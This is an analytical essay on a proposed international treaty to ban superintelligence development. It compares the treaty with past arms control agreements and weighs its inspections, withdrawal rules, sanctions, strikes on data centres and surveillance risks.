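The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. In the 1970s it set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed germs for war, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

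The case shows that a state can run a huge programme behind a civilian front for more than 15 years. It does not show that inspections fail, because the convention had no inspectors. A large data centre would be easier to notice than a laboratory, but a secret group of AI researchers might not be.

Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating, but enforcement failed. In 1992 they found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. After a decade of disputes and a partial freeze, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea claimed it needed to give only one more day because it had served the rest during an earlier threat to leave.

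To prevent a repeat, Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. A government planning to race would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China put switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. That would make leaving much less attractive, but either side could also use the switches as a weapon in an unrelated crisis.

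The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best record of the three. By 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention has been less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators found that its government used sarin in 2017.

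Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site in another member state, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. No member requested one in the first 25 years, partly because governments feared a political quarrel or a demand in return.

The AI agreement borrows these inspections but weakens them. It allows 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but every member of the Executive Council must consent to each one. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so the agreement, read literally, lets either country block an inspection of its own territory. Drafters could fix this by copying the chemical weapons rule, if both governments would accept it.

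### When a single violation could be fatal

Past arms treaties could survive some cheating because a few hidden missiles would not decide a war. In the 1980s the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze argued that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. But one uncontrolled superintelligence might end human history, and nobody knows how large a violation would have to be to produce one.

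The low limit on training gives governments some time to find a secret run. Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100s, about the most that might escape detection by satellite. At the same realistic speed, the chips would need about five months to match the training of GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If other governments had a 20% chance of discovering the site each month, the chance of finding it before the run ended would be 67%. With a 40% chance each month, that rises to 92%. GPT-5 did not escape human control, so a dangerous run would probably take longer, unless secret research had produced much better methods.

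The chance of stopping every secret project falls as more groups cheat. If there were ten independent projects and governments had a 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 60%.

Even so, an imperfect ban may be much better than none. Let *f* be the chance that somebody builds superintelligence in secret while the ban lasts, *s* the chance that this ends in catastrophe, and *r* the chance of catastrophe over the same period without a ban. The ban lowers the risk if

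*f* × *s* < *r*.

If *r* is 10% and *f* is 20%, the ban helps as long as *s* is below 50%. A secret project would probably be more dangerous than an open one, because it would have fewer outside critics and more reason to hurry, but it would have to be five times as dangerous to cancel the ban's benefit. If any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, as some people think, then *s* is 100% and *r* is the chance that somebody builds one without a ban, so any ban that made building one less likely would help. The formula leaves out the harm that enforcement might do.

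### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, the agreement would allow what Scher and colleagues call "Protective Actions": cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. States could take these actions against members and non-members.

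Sanctions have a mixed record. They helped bring Iran to the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but UN sanctions in place since 2006 have not stopped North Korea's nuclear program. Sanctions also work slowly, so a country that already had 100,000 chips could finish a large training run before an embargo had much effect.

Military force is faster but can leave the attackers knowing less. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre would similarly stop one project but give the survivors good reason to move underground and keep inspectors out.

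Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues reply that states will always defend themselves against what they see as a mortal threat, whatever a treaty allows. They think it is safer to write down in advance when force is acceptable. Their rules would require an attacker to publish its reasons, attack only AI targets, take no territory and stop once the threat had ended. Other treaty members would promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression.

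These rules might prevent some misunderstandings, but a government whose cities are under attack is unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate, and countries outside the agreement would not have made one. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this right to attacks that are about to happen, but training a model is not an attack in the usual sense.

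The greatest danger may be an attack based on a false alarm. A state could strike on its own judgement that it had "credible evidence", without asking the Council first. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Evidence about AI could be even harder to interpret, since a secret data centre might be used to train a superintelligence or to break codes. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

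Advocates can answer that force would rarely be needed if everyone believed the threat of it. That may be true for a small country outside the agreement. But the United States and China would have to keep to the agreement mainly because both governments feared superintelligence. If they stopped fearing it, the threat of bombing would be more likely to start a war than to save the ban.

### Surveillance, and the power of two governments

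The scheme would give officials new powers over people who had done nothing wrong. Officials could follow researchers' careers, question them about their work, examine training data and demand records of chip purchases. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against dissidents who work as programmers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They answer that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and that narrow powers, transparency and international control would limit abuse. They also want to avoid monitoring people's home computers, which they consider morally undesirable. They think restricting research now would keep training from becoming efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on a home computer.

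Their other reply is that building superintelligence would help tyrants more, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument is hard to reconcile with the main case for a ban, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, it will not give its owners lasting power. The reply is useful mainly against people who expect developers to solve the control problem, since they still have to decide whom they would trust with a superintelligence that can be controlled.

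Other countries object that any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized language model could be refused by either country's inspectors. Countries that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power already lies and that a small council can act quickly. It is fairer in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, because the AI agreement would ban superintelligence for everyone, including the two states in charge.

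The Council could later admit states with special influence over AI, and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, would have a strong claim to a seat. Taiwan makes most of the chips but would probably not get a seat, because Beijing regards it as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does with nuclear technology. Taiwan would then be opening its most valuable factories to inspectors under rules that Beijing could veto.
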